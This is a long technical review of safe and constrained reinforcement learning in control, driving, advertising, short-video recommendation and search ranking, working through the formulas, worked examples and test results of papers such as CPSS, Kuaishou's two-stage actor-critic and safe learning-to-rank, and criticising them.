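Suppose a room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, and the policy wants to set two heaters to 2 and 1. One unit on the first heater adds 0.6 degrees by the next step, and one unit on the second adds 0.8. The predicted temperature is 26 degrees, so λ is 1 and the layer changes the settings to 1.4 and 0.2, which lowers the prediction to exactly 25. The layer cuts the second heater more because each unit on it raises the temperature more.

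Unlike a shield, the layer doesn't need engineers to describe the whole environment. Dalal and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict $g$, using data from 1,000 episodes of random actions in each task. However, the layer accounts only for the next step, so it suits physical systems in which a small correction now can prevent a violation. The researchers also set the limits slightly inside the real boundaries to leave room for momentum.

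In four simulated tasks, where the agent had to move a ball or a spaceship without leaving a safe area, the layer prevented every violation in ten training runs per task. An agent penalized for approaching the boundary still broke the limit in a significant share of its test episodes, even with the best of six penalty zones. The agent with the safety layer also learned faster, because each violation ended an episode and left the other agents with less practice.

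This excellent result doesn't prove that the method is safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes the method as probabilistic, since a learned model can miss an unsafe action. A hard guarantee requires a model that covers all safety-relevant behavior, including its own errors. In the paper's tests on two control problems, methods with such a model were always safe. Replacing unsafe actions did best on average, ahead of moving them to the nearest safe action, so the smallest correction isn't necessarily the best for learning.

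When Dalal and colleagues collected training data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network predicted more accurately, but the safety layer worked less well than when they used a new random action at every step. Companies that train on logs from a steady existing policy could have the same problem.

The linear formula would also fit Taobao's problem poorly. Raising an ad's coefficient doesn't change the page's ad share until the ad overtakes a product, and then the share jumps by 10 percentage points. With only ten places on the page, counting the ads is simpler and more reliable.

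### Turning a total budget into changing limits

Neither a page limit nor a safety layer automatically keeps a running total under control. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, proposes the Constraint Projection Safety Shield (CPSS), which derives a limit for each step from what is left of a total budget:

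$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t + \epsilon}\; g_t .$$

$B$ is the total cost budget, $C_t$ is the cost so far, $T-t$ is the number of steps left, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when conditions become riskier, such as in dense traffic. If the policy's action would cost more than $\tau_t$, CPSS replaces it with a safer one.

With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and $g_t = 1$, the initial limit is about 0.1 per step. If the first 50 steps cost 2 in total, the remaining 8 allows about 0.16 per step. No step may use more than what is left, so the total can't exceed the budget as long as CPSS knows each action's cost in advance and always has a replacement within the limit.

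When the shield works, the formula keeps the limit steady or loosens it as the budget runs down, although Tomashevskiy describes the limit as tightening. Each step uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, which leaves at least as large a share for each later step. Only a riskier environment or a step that exceeds its limit can lower the limit. After 99 steps without any cost, the last step could use nearly the entire budget of 10. A system in which one very costly action is unacceptable would still need a fixed ceiling, like Taobao's page limit.

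The rule also lets a system save unused ad allowance for later, but not use later allowance early. If Taobao used it in the earlier example, with 600 ads for 200 requests, the morning limit would start at three ads per page. The site could show two ads per page in the morning and four in the evening, but not four in the morning and two in the evening, which would be more profitable. Taobao's upper level can use allowance from later hours early, at the risk of exceeding the cap if traffic falls.

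Tomashevskiy tested CPSS on four simulated driving tasks: merging, highway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. The cost depended on how close the car was to other vehicles or to the edge of the track, and the replacement action was the one with the lowest predicted risk. Across all tasks and four levels of change in traffic, the average collision rate fell from 8.2 to 0.7 percent.

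| Task | Same policy without a shield | With CPSS |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Highway | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Intersection | 4.5% | 0.7% |
| Racetrack | 8.6% | 0.3% |

These are large reductions, but the only comparison is with the same policy without a shield. A shield with a fixed limit might have done just as well, so the tests don't show that changing the limit helps. Tomashevskiy also reports no rewards or intervention rates, so a shield that prevented collisions by making cars stop would look just as good in this table.

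CPSS also helped less in some conditions. The merging policy's collision rate under the strongest traffic changes was 2.5 percent without CPSS and 2.0 percent with it. Averaged over the four tasks, the collision rate with CPSS rose from about 0.15 percent in steady traffic to 1.0 percent under the strongest changes. The smallest distance to other vehicles or boundaries was also lower with CPSS in 15 of the 16 settings. Tomashevskiy takes this to mean that the shield intervenes selectively, but the result is surprising for a shield whose cost function is based on closeness.

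CPSS checks only an action's immediate cost. Suppose the remaining budget is 5 and the current limit is 2. CPSS allows an action with an immediate cost of 1, even if it makes at least 6 more in costs unavoidable. The method in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) would block that action, because it permits an action only if the remaining budget covers its expected future cost under the safest policy. Brahmanage and Kumar add that subtracting each cost from the budget is enough only when outcomes are certain. When outcomes are random, an unlucky one can leave the agent in a state where no action fits the remaining budget, so their method updates the budget differently.

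This kind of check requires a good estimate of future costs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares learned estimates of future costs with the remaining budget, and its bound on the total cost includes terms for the errors in those estimates.

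## Short-video recommendation at Kuaishou and limits that protect users

Taobao's limits are based on the number of ads, regardless of how visitors respond to them, whereas Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, built a recommender around users' responses to videos. The company mainly wants people to keep watching, because watch time correlates with the number of people who use the app each day. It also wants them to like, share and comment on videos, and a recommender that maximizes only watch time could reduce some of those responses.

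Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, set this up as a CMDP. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, presented a later conference version with more tests. A session starts when someone opens the app and ends when they leave. The agent picks one video at a time and receives a separate reward for each kind of response. If $V_1^\pi$ is the expected total watch time under policy π, and $V_2^\pi$ to $V_m^\pi$ are the expected totals of the other responses, the problem is

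$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[V_1^\pi(s)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[V_i^\pi(s)\big] \ge C_i, \quad i = 2,\dots,m,$$

where $C_i$ is the lowest acceptable total for response $i$. A floor like this works in the same way as a cost limit if each like counts as a negative cost.

The 2022 version explains that watch time comes first because companies compete for attention, and a minute spent on one app can't be spent on another. People can share videos on several apps, though, so Kuaishou can accept losing a few shares.

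### Why one critic and a set of prices did not suit Kuaishou

Cai and colleagues argue that some responses are too rare for the obvious approach, which is to add the responses to watch time, each with its own multiplier, and train one critic on the sum. Every view produces some watch time, but in Kuaishou's public KuaiRand data only 1.6 percent of views lead to a like and 0.24 percent to a comment. Suppose watch time typically varies by 20 seconds from one video to the next, and a comment counts as much as 5 seconds. Comments then make the total vary by only about a quarter of a second, so the critic must learn from a signal some 80 times smaller than the noise around it.

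A single critic also has to use the same discount factor for watch time and interactions, but in live experiments, Cai and colleagues got the best results with 0.95 for watch time and 0 for interactions. At 0.95, watch time twenty videos later still counts for 36 percent of its value, while at 0 only the current video matters.

To test separate critics, the researchers trained both kinds on a day of platform data with the same discount factor. The separate critics' estimates correlated more strongly with the actual totals, by 0.19 percent for watch time and 0.14 percent for interactions. These improvements are tiny, but Cai and colleagues consider 0.1 percent enough to matter in production.

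Choosing the multipliers is also difficult. Trying five values for each of four multipliers would take 625 training runs. RCPO avoids such a search by adjusting its multiplier during training, but it needs a value of $C_i$ to adjust toward, and according to the 2022 version, this value was hard to specify in practice. The problem statement therefore includes the floors, but the method never uses a number for them, so nobody can check whether the finished system violates them.

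### Two stages

In the first stage, Kuaishou trains a separate actor and critic for each secondary response. For example, it trains the policy for likes to maximize likes, regardless of watch time.

The second stage trains the main policy to increase watch time while staying close to all of these policies. Each update solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[A_1(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) \le \epsilon_i, \quad i = 2,\dots,m,$$

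where $A_1$ is the advantage in watch time and $\pi_i$ is the first-stage policy for response $i$. CPO uses a similar distance to keep each new policy near the previous one. Here, being close to a policy that collects many likes takes the place of a floor on likes.

With a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each distance and Λ for their sum, the solution is

$$\pi^*(a|s) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=2}^{m} \pi_i(a|s)^{\lambda_i/\Lambda}\; \exp\!\big(A_1(s,a)/\Lambda\big).$$

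The first part is a weighted geometric mean of the first-stage policies. The second part shifts probability toward videos that people watch for longer, and a smaller Λ makes the shift larger. The following example has three videos and one first-stage policy, so Λ equals λ.

| Video | First-stage policy | Watch-time advantage | Result at λ = 10 | Result at λ = 1 | Result at λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
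| A | 50% | −1 | 46% | 18% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 31% | 29% | 0% |
| C | 20% | +1 | 23% | 53% | 100% |

With several first-stage policies, a low probability from any one of them sharply lowers the geometric mean. If the policy for likes shows a video 50 percent of the time and the policy for shares shows it 2 percent of the time, the geometric mean is 10 percent, while the ordinary average is 26 percent. Kuaishou uses the same λ for every response because that is more practical in production, but this means it can't protect comments more strongly than shares.

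The theorem by Cai and colleagues gives only the form of the solution, so it doesn't prove their claim that staying close "effectively guarantees" the other responses. A small distance can still allow a large loss when a response is rare. Suppose the first-stage policy gets likes on 1.6 percent of views, all from a few videos that users always like. A main policy that never shows those videos, and otherwise chooses in the same proportions, gets no likes. Its distance from the first-stage policy is only $-\ln(1-0.016)$, or about 0.016, so a constraint with ε = 0.02 would permit it. Real policies are unlikely to reach this worst case, but only tests can show how much of each response they keep.

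### Tests on logged views

The KuaiRand dataset contains 68 million views by 26,858 users. The tests used the 150 most-viewed videos and estimated each policy's results by reweighting the log. The weights were capped so that a few unusual views could not dominate the estimates. User responses include "hate", a negative signal that follows about one view in 2,000.

The table shows changes relative to a policy that imitates the logged recommendations. DeepFM is a supervised model without reinforcement learning. The Pareto method searches for a policy where no response can improve without another getting worse, and it does not prioritize watch time.

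| Method | Watch time | Clicks | Likes | Comments | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFM | +0.5% | +4.0% | +12.8% | +2.6% | −8.3% |
| RCPO, one critic | +1.7% | +3.2% | +12.6% | +12.5% | +28.1% |
| RCPO, several critics | +1.1% | +3.4% | +11.0% | +5.8% | −8.5% |
| Pareto | −7.4% | +1.9% | −4.9% | +5.2% | −57.0% |
| Two-stage method | +2.2% | +4.4% | +18.8% | +15.6% | −18.8% |

The two-stage method did best on every measure except hate responses. RCPO with one critic improved every positive response but also raised hate responses by 28 percent. Hate responses fell when RCPO used a separate critic for each response, which fits the argument that a single critic learns rare signals poorly.

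However, the estimates for hate depend heavily on the metric. Cai and colleagues also scored the policies by discounted cumulative gain, which gives more weight to responses near the top of a ranking. On that measure, the Pareto method's 57 percent reduction in hate becomes a 4 percent increase, and the two-stage method's reduction shrinks from 19 percent to 1 percent. The two-stage method's gain in watch time also shrinks, to 0.4 percent, about the same as DeepFM's.

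The researchers also varied λ between 0.00001 and 0.1. As expected, watch time fell as λ rose. But interactions were best at 0.0001 and got worse at higher values, even though a higher λ keeps the main policy closer to the policies that maximize interactions. Raising λ is therefore not a dependable way to protect a response. Cai and colleagues conclude that too strong a constraint interferes with learning. Another possible reason is that a compromise between four policies with different aims may not be good at any of them.

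A second test used 257,932 TripAdvisor hotel reviews, with the overall rating as the main goal and seven specific ratings, such as cleanliness and location, as secondary goals. The two-stage method tied with the version of RCPO with several critics on the overall rating, at 3.99, and scored highest on five of the seven specific ratings.

### The live test

In the live system, the policy produces a list of numbers that describes which topics the user is likely to want. A ranking function then compares this list with a similar description of each candidate video and shows the best match.

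For the A/B test, Kuaishou randomly split users into five groups. The existing recommender, a supervised ranking model, served 80 percent of users, and each of four new policies served 5 percent. The new policies trained online for a couple of days, then the team froze them and compared all five groups within a single day. The table gives changes relative to the existing recommender. The second row comes from the 2022 version and the others from the 2023 version.

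| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, one critic | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Combined reward, two critics | +0.283% | −1.075% | −0.519% | −0.773% |
| First stage only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Both stages | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

According to Cai and colleagues, a change of 0.1 percent in watch time or 1 percent in interactions is statistically significant on this platform, so the full method clearly beat the existing recommender on watch time, shares and downloads, while its drop in comments could be due to chance. The gain in watch time is only about 14 seconds for someone who watches for an hour. Compared with the combined reward, the full method's main advantage is in shares, where it leads by about 4 percentage points. Its lead in watch time is only 0.07 points, which is below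 the threshold for significance.

The second stage's gain in shares was about a third smaller than the first stage's, but its gain in watch time was roughly three times as large. Kuaishou evidently considered this trade-off worthwhile, since it fully launched the method on its platform.

The live test doesn't show how RCPO would perform with the adjustable multiplier that Tessler and colleagues designed. The 2023 version labels the first row of the table RCPO, but the 2022 version reports identical figures for an ordinary actor-critic learner with a fixed weight on interactions. The two-critic policy, which the 2022 version calls RCPO, also had a fixed multiplier.

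The test was also simpler than the method because it combined shares, downloads and comments into one reward for interacting with a video. The first stage therefore needed only one policy, and the test didn't require the search over many multipliers that motivated the method. Combining the responses also means that an increase in shares can make up for a fall in comments, and comments fell under all four policies. Cai and colleagues attribute the fall in comments to a natural trade-off between commenting and watching.

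### What the floors protect

If someone watches videos about extreme dieting until two in the morning and likes and shares many of them, their watch time raises the main objective, and their likes and shares help meet the floors. Only pressing the hate button would count against these recommendations, and the live test didn't include that signal.

Kuaishou's secondary responses carry some information about what users want. A like is better evidence of satisfaction than a video that kept playing, and the first-stage policy raised watch time even though it ignored watch time, which suggests that people were seeing videos they found more interesting. But the floors are meant to keep several measures of business success from falling while another rises. In a brief for US policymakers, the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) counts clicks, likes, shares and streams all as engagement. It reports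 links between maximizing predicted engagement and problematic overuse, lower satisfaction and the spread of harmful information, and notes that people impulsively like or view things they may regret. Adding a floor on one kind of engagement to a system that maximizes another does not address these problems.

To limit harm, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) suggests looking at a user's trajectory, meaning the sequence of items the person saw and how they reacted. One false video about vaccines may do little harm, but a feed that gradually fills with them is a serious problem. Reinforcement learning suits this task because it already plans over sequences. But someone has to decide which content is harmful, including content that breaks no platform rule, and then score it.

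### Limiting exposure for the worst-off users

Singh, Beutel and colleagues took this approach in *Building Healthy Recommendation Sequences for Everyone* (2020). As *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it, their recommender maximizes positive feedback while limiting each user's cumulative exposure to health risk. It learns with a policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, and measures risk by CVaR. If $F$ is the total positive feedback in a user's sequence and $H$ is the total health risk of the items in it, a problem of this kind is

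$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[F] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[H] \le d .$$

CVaR matters here because a limit on average exposure can concentrate risky content on the people most drawn to it. Suppose a platform has 100 users and may show an average of two risky videos per user. Each risky video adds 1 minute of watch time for 90 of the users and 5 minutes for the other ten, who find this content hard to stop watching. The policy that maximizes watch time meets the limit by showing all 200 risky videos to those ten people, 20 each, which adds 1,000 minutes.

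Now suppose the limit of two risky videos applies to the average among the 10 percent of users with the highest exposure, which here means ten people. The platform then does best by showing two to everybody, which brings 280 minutes of extra watch time instead of 1,000. The limit removes most of the extra watch time because most of it came from the people the limit is meant to protect.

Even this limit doesn't account for differences in how exposure affects users. Two dieting videos may do more harm to someone with an eating disorder than twenty would do to someone else, and a single health score per video can't reflect that. The score would have to depend on the user too, so the platform would need to infer who is vulnerable.

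An experiment in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* shows the same kind of trade-off. Its agents recommended ads over 15 steps to maximize clicks, with or without a limit on tail risk. The agents with a limit had a lower average return but did better in the worst cases. However, risk was measured in clicks, so the worst cases were customers who clicked little, not customers who were harmed.

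Togashi, Oka and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Collaborative Filtering*, similarly use CVaR to improve recommendations for the least satisfied users, partly to reduce the risk of losing them. This helps people whom an average would neglect. But because the method targets low satisfaction, it does not protect someone who is very satisfied with a stream of harmful videos. CVaR gives the most weight to the worst outcomes, and it limits harm only if the outcome being measured is harm.

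### Users who change and harm that appears late

Recommendations also change what people want. *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) builds this into a simulator with 3,883 films, each with a score for violence. The simulated users slowly become addicted to certain categories, and the agent's reward trades off their interest against the violence of the films. Like Pearl's variance penalty, this doesn't set a limit, so the agent can keep recommending violent films that interest the user enough, however many the user has already seen. A limit on the total would eventually stop it from recommending more.

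Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, study the long-run result of such changes. They work out when a user's interests settle at a stable point, then look for the policy that best balances clicks and harm there. In a film recommendation simulation that starts from real data, their policies did better than the baselines on both. Their method also trades harm against clicks instead of setting a limit on harm, but unlike a fixed exposure score, it accounts for how today's recommendations affect how much harmful content a person will choose later.

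Harm can also come from the amount of use. Patania, Papini and Ognibene pair a module that maximizes engagement with one that discourages excessive sessions. They tested this design on simulated users who differ in impulsivity, with 200 runs per user type, and found less addictive use than with a standard recommender. Discouraging excessive sessions conflicts directly with Kuaishou's goal, since the second module treats some additional watch time as harmful.

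In all of these designs, the system can measure harm soon after it shows an item. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) considers content that increases engagement at first but does damage later, for example when misinformation drives users away. A system may penalize such content when the damage becomes visible, but once the penalty fades, the same policy in the same situation can recommend it again, which the paper calls replay. To test for replay, researchers expose the system to harmful content, let the penalty decay, and then repeat the original situation with the policy frozen.

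The paper argues that CPO and Lagrangian methods don't solve this problem, because they change the agent's objective but the platform still responds to the same input in the same way. A Lagrange multiplier can behave like this. In the earlier two-bid example, it fell whenever costs were low, and the expensive bids came back. A limit on cumulative exposure is less vulnerable if the agent's state includes how much risky content each person has already seen, because the second encounter is then a different situation from the first. But the limit can count only content that already has a risk score, and content whose harm nobody has recognized yet will have a score of zero.

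## Ranking systems that may not do worse than the one already running

Most of the limits in earlier sections depend on a number that someone has to choose, such as a return of 3 dollars per dollar spent or two risky videos per user. A company that already runs a system it trusts can instead require a new policy to do no worse than this baseline policy, or at most a few percent worse. Alibaba applies this kind of limit when its bidding agents explore, as the next section describes. In search and recommendation, the main difficulty is predicting how well a new ranking will do before any user has seen it.

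### Estimating an untested ranking from old clicks

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS), the reweighting that Horizon applies to its logs, works poorly for whole rankings, because there are too many of them. Ten items can fill the top five positions in 30,240 ways, and most of these never appear in the log. (Pinterest also uses reweighted logs, to choose settings for a bid controller, which a later section covers.)

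Researchers therefore reweight single items, which requires a model of how people click. In the simplest one, the position-based model, users click an item if they look at its position and find the item relevant, and their chance of looking depends only on the position. An item's exposure is the chance that a user looks at it, averaged over the rankings a policy produces. Let $\rho_0(d)$ be the exposure of item $d$ under the running policy and $\rho(d)$ its exposure under the new one. If $c_i(d)$ is 1 when the user clicked the item in search $i$ and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of clicks per search is

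$$\hat U(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{d}\frac{\rho(d)}{\rho_0(d)}\,c_i(d).$$

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (2016) developed this approach for learning from clicks. The estimate is right on average if the click model is right, but it can be far off for items that few people saw. Suppose everyone looks at position 1 and only 4 percent look at position 5. If a new ranking moves an item to the top that was always in position 5, each of its past clicks counts 25 times. If a quarter of users would find the item relevant, 100 searches bring one click on average, which gives the correct estimate of 25 clicks at the top. But there is a 37 percent chance of no clicks and an estimate of 0, and a 26 percent chance of at least two clicks and an estimate of 50 or more.

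An algorithm that searches for the best ranking makes this worse because it promotes items that got clicks by chance. Meituan's bidder similarly favored bids whose cost it underestimated.

### Waiting for enough evidence

One solution is to keep the old policy until the evidence for the new one is strong. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) proposes an algorithm called SEA, which calculates a margin of error for each policy's estimated reward. It deploys the new policy only when the low end of that policy's range reaches the high end of the old one's. If the new policy's estimate is 0.30 ± 0.04 and the old one's is 0.25 ± 0.02, SEA keeps the old policy, because 0.26 is below 0.27. Once the margins shrink to 0.03 and 0.01, it switches. The new policy then collects clicks on rankings that the old one never showed.

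Rare actions lengthen the wait because the margin includes a term that grows with the largest possible weight. If rewards are at most 1 and the rarest action has a probability of 1 in 1,000, this term alone stays above 0.01 until the log has about 860,000 records.

Jagerman and colleagues prove that at any given time, SEA avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1-2\delta$, or 90 percent at their setting of $\delta = 0.05$. This guarantee covers a single check, but SEA checks after every interaction, so the chance of at least one mistake can be higher. The margin also assumes that the policy was fixed before anyone looked at the test data, but SEA trains and tests on the same records. Engineers could avoid this overlap by keeping part of the log for testing only.

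### A penalty for moving exposure

SEA chooses between two finished policies. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, instead trains the new policy to stay near the old one while data are scarce. The method divides each exposure by the total $Z$, so that the resulting shares $\rho'$ add up to 1, and measures how far the new shares are from the old ones:

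$$d_2 = \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\sum_d \rho_0'(d)\Big(\frac{\rho'(d)}{\rho_0'(d)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

This average over searches $q$ equals 1 when nothing changes, and it rises most when an item that had little exposure gets a lot. The new policy maximizes

$$\hat U(\pi) - \sqrt{\frac{Z}{N}\cdot\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\; d_2}\,,$$

where δ is the accepted chance of error. For example, suppose users look at three positions with probabilities of 1, 0.6 and 0.4, the running policy always shows A, B, C, and δ is 0.05.

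| New ranking | $d_2$ | Penalty after 400 searches | Penalty after 40,000 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | 0.308 | 0.031 |
| A, C, B | 1.08 | 0.321 | 0.032 |
| B, A, C | 1.21 | 0.340 | 0.034 |
| C, B, A | 1.63 | 0.394 | 0.039 |

After 400 searches, the reversed ranking replaces the current one only if its estimate is at least 0.085 clicks per search higher. After 40,000 searches, a difference of 0.0085 is enough. A penalty based on whole rankings would treat the last three rows as equally different from the original. With one logged click, this penalty produces a policy that usually shows the old ranking and occasionally shows a very different one, whereas the exposure penalty moves the clicked item up a little.

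Gupta proves that, with probability $1-\delta$, a policy's true performance is at least the penalized estimate minus a further $\sqrt{(1-\delta)/(\delta N)}$. (The bound in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization* (2023), an earlier version of this work, lacked the last term. It is the same for every policy, so the correction weakens the guarantee but doesn't change which policy the method picks.)

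The bound doesn't support the thesis's conclusion that the new ranking will be at least as good as the running one. In the example, the bound's last term is 0.218 after 400 searches, so even the unchanged ranking has a lower bound 0.53 clicks below its estimate. The method picks the policy with the highest lower bound, and that policy could still do worse than the running one by about 0.53 clicks. To rule this out, the method would have to compare the new policy's lower bound with the high end of the running policy's range, as SEA does. The evidence that the method is safe therefore comes more from its test results than from the theorem.

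### Tests with up to a billion interactions

Gupta used three public collections of search queries with human relevance grades: Yahoo! Webscope, MSLR-WEB30k and Istella. A ranker trained on 3 percent of the grades served as the running system. It showed five results per query, and a program simulated clicks using the position-based model. The clicks were noisy. A simulated user who looked at a result had a 20 percent chance of clicking it if it had the lowest grade and a 30 percent chance if it had the highest. The table shows NDCG@5, a score of at most 1 that rewards putting relevant results near the top, averaged over ten runs.

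| | Yahoo! | MSLR | Istella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running ranker | 0.677 | 0.435 | 0.635 |
| IPS, 400 interactions | 0.659 | 0.389 | 0.576 |
| With exposure penalty, 400 interactions | 0.677 | 0.434 | 0.635 |
| IPS, 1 billion interactions | 0.730 | 0.481 | 0.706 |
| With exposure penalty, 1 billion interactions | 0.730 | 0.480 | 0.706 |
| Interactions IPS needed to match the running ranker | 1,100 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
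| Interactions needed with the penalty | 125 | 350 | 400 |

The penalty removed most of the early losses without measurably reducing long-run performance. A penalty based on whole rankings did much worse, with a score of 0.449 on Istella after 400 interactions.

However, below 125 to 400 interactions, the new policy was worse than the running ranker even with the exposure penalty, because the method had to estimate the running ranker's behavior from the log. A company that knows its own ranker's probabilities might avoid this. At 400 interactions, the method only matches the running ranker, so a company could do as well by not deploying anything yet. A large search engine collects 11,000 interactions very quickly, so the method would be most useful on small sites and for rare queries.

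Gupta attributes the early losses of IPS to its high variance, but large weights can explain only part of them. Training replaced any exposure below $10/\sqrt N$ with that value. With 400 interactions the minimum is 0.5, so no click can have a weight above 2. A learner that used no weights did about as badly with the same number of interactions, which suggests the main problem was the small number of clicks.

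### Clicks that depend on trust

People also click results simply because a search engine put them first. *Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024) extends the method to a model in which the chance of a click at position $k$ is $a_k R + b_k$, where $R$ is the item's relevance and $b_k$ is the chance of a click on an irrelevant item. In the paper's simulation, $b_k$ is 65 percent at the top and 8 percent in fifth place.

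They also replace IPS with a doubly robust estimate, which starts from a model's prediction of relevance and uses clicks only to correct it. Suppose the model predicts a relevance of 0.4 for an item that is always in fifth place, where $a_5$ is 0.52. The expected click rate is 0.52 × 0.4 + 0.08, or 28.8 percent. If the actual rate is 34 percent, the difference of 5.2 percentage points is divided by 0.52, which adds 0.1 to the relevance and raises it to 0.5. The correction is small when the prediction is good, so noise in the clicks affects the estimate less.

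Without a safeguard, this method did much worse than the running ranker when it had fewer than 100,000 interactions. With an exposure penalty, it caught up within about 500 interactions. But the main tests set δ to 0.95, so the theorem guarantees the bound with a probability of only 5 percent, which is almost no assurance. The bound also requires the click model and its values of $a_k$ and $b_k$ to be correct.

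### Limiting change without trusting the clicks

Gupta and colleagues' other method, proximal ranking policy optimization (PRPO), limits how much credit the learner gets for changing an item's exposure, and this limit needs no click model. Suppose the permitted range is 0.5 to 2 times the current exposure, and the running ranker gives an item an exposure of 0.2. The learner gets credit for raising it to 0.4 if the item seems good, or lowering it to 0.1 if the item seems bad. Going further brings no extra credit, however many clicks appear to support it.

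Gupta and colleagues call this unconditional safety. They prove that for any loss a company is willing to accept, some range keeps the change in performance within it. But the proof sets both ends of the range to 1, so the ranking can't change. It doesn't show how much performance could fall with a range of 0.5 to 2. If all items kept at least half of their exposure, expected performance couldn't fall by more than half. PRPO doesn't ensure that they will, because it only removes the incentive for larger changes. An item can still lose most of its exposure when others move above it.

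To test the method, the researchers reversed the simulated users' behavior so that they mostly clicked irrelevant results. With both ends of the range at 1, PRPO stayed at the running ranker's level after about 400 queries. With wider ranges, the largest drops were about 12 percent on Yahoo!, 10 percent on MSLR and 20 percent on Istella. The doubly robust method with an exposure penalty got much worse as data accumulated, at every setting. Its penalty shrinks as the log grows, on the assumption that more clicks mean better evidence, so a large amount of misleading data removes the protection.

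PRPO would have a similar weakness at the setting that did well in the normal tests. There, the range ran from $100/N$ to $N/100$, widening with the number of interactions $N$. At 1,000 interactions, it already allowed a tenfold change in either direction. The reversed-click tests used fixed ranges instead. A company therefore has to choose between a widening range, which lets the ranker keep improving, and a fixed one, which still protects it if the clicks are misleading.

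Real users are unlikely to click in reverse, but they may not follow the model either. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) tested several standard corrections for position on logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Users in the logs clearly preferred the top positions, so the corrections should have helped. They reliably improved click predictions but did not consistently improve rankings as judged by experts. The 2016 paper that developed exposure weighting for ranking found substantial improvements on a working search engine, so the corrections can work in practice. But a simulation whose clicks follow the learner's own model can't show whether they will work on a particular site.

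### Thompson sampling with a floor at Facebook

The Amsterdam methods learn from clicks on rankings that the running system chose. Facebook faced a related problem when it tried new actions on live traffic to choose the resolution for video uploads. A higher resolution looks better but takes longer to upload, so the connection is more likely to fail and the user is more likely to give up. In *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandit Problems with Auxiliary Safety Constraints*, Daulton, Singh and colleagues (2019) wanted to raise quality without making uploads less reliable than under the existing policy.

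Thompson sampling is a way to explore. The agent keeps a probability distribution over models that could explain its data. For each decision, it draws one model at random and takes the best action under that model. The predicted value of an unfamiliar action varies widely between draws, so the agent tries it now and then, and the results narrow the range of predictions.

Facebook's version adds a check. If the baseline would choose action $b$ in situation $x$, the agent may choose action $a$ only if

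$$\tilde f^{(c)}(x,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\tilde f^{(c)}(x,b),$$

where $\tilde f^{(c)}$ is the chance of a successful upload in the sampled model and α is the largest permitted relative drop. The baseline action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options.

In one example round, a phone has a slow connection and α = 0.03. The baseline would upload at 480p, and a failed upload gives zero reward.

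| Resolution | Sampled chance of success | Reward for success | Expected reward | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360p | 97% | 1.00 | 0.970 | Yes |
| 480p | 95% | 1.05 | 0.998 | Yes |
| 720p | 93% | 1.09 | 1.014 | Yes |
| 1080p | 91% | 1.12 | 1.019 | No |

The floor is 0.97 × 95, or 92.15 percent. The agent discards 1080p, even though that resolution has the highest expected reward, and uploads at 720p. It then records whether the upload succeeded and updates its distribution.

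The check can approve an action that breaks the limit, because it relies on drawn chances that may be wrong. Suppose the chances in the table are the true ones, but the next draw puts 1080p at 93 percent and 480p at 94 percent. The floor falls to 91.2 percent, 1080p passes, and the agent breaks the real limit. Such mistakes become rarer as data accumulate, provided the model can represent how success depends on the phone, network and video. Daulton and colleagues don't prove a guarantee, but they suggest giving the agent a stricter α than the company requires. Later work on the approach includes *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025).

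### Results in simulation and on real uploads

Daulton and colleagues tested their Thompson sampling method on 1,000 simulated problems with 100 actions each, in which the most rewarding action always broke the limit. They compared it with two versions of an older algorithm that deviates from the baseline only when it is highly confident. The version that applied the limit to each decision never broke it but hardly improved on the baseline. The version that applied the limit to the running total earned more, but at larger values of α it broke the per-decision limit over 40 percent of the time. Thompson sampling earned far more than the baseline, and its violations came mostly early in learning.

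The researchers prefer a limit on each decision for fairness. With a limit on the total, the platform could make uploads less reliable for people with high-quality videos and offset this with reliable uploads elsewhere. A per-decision limit prevents that, but it also preserves any unfairness in the baseline. If people in one country already have many failed uploads, the new policy may continue to fail them just as often.

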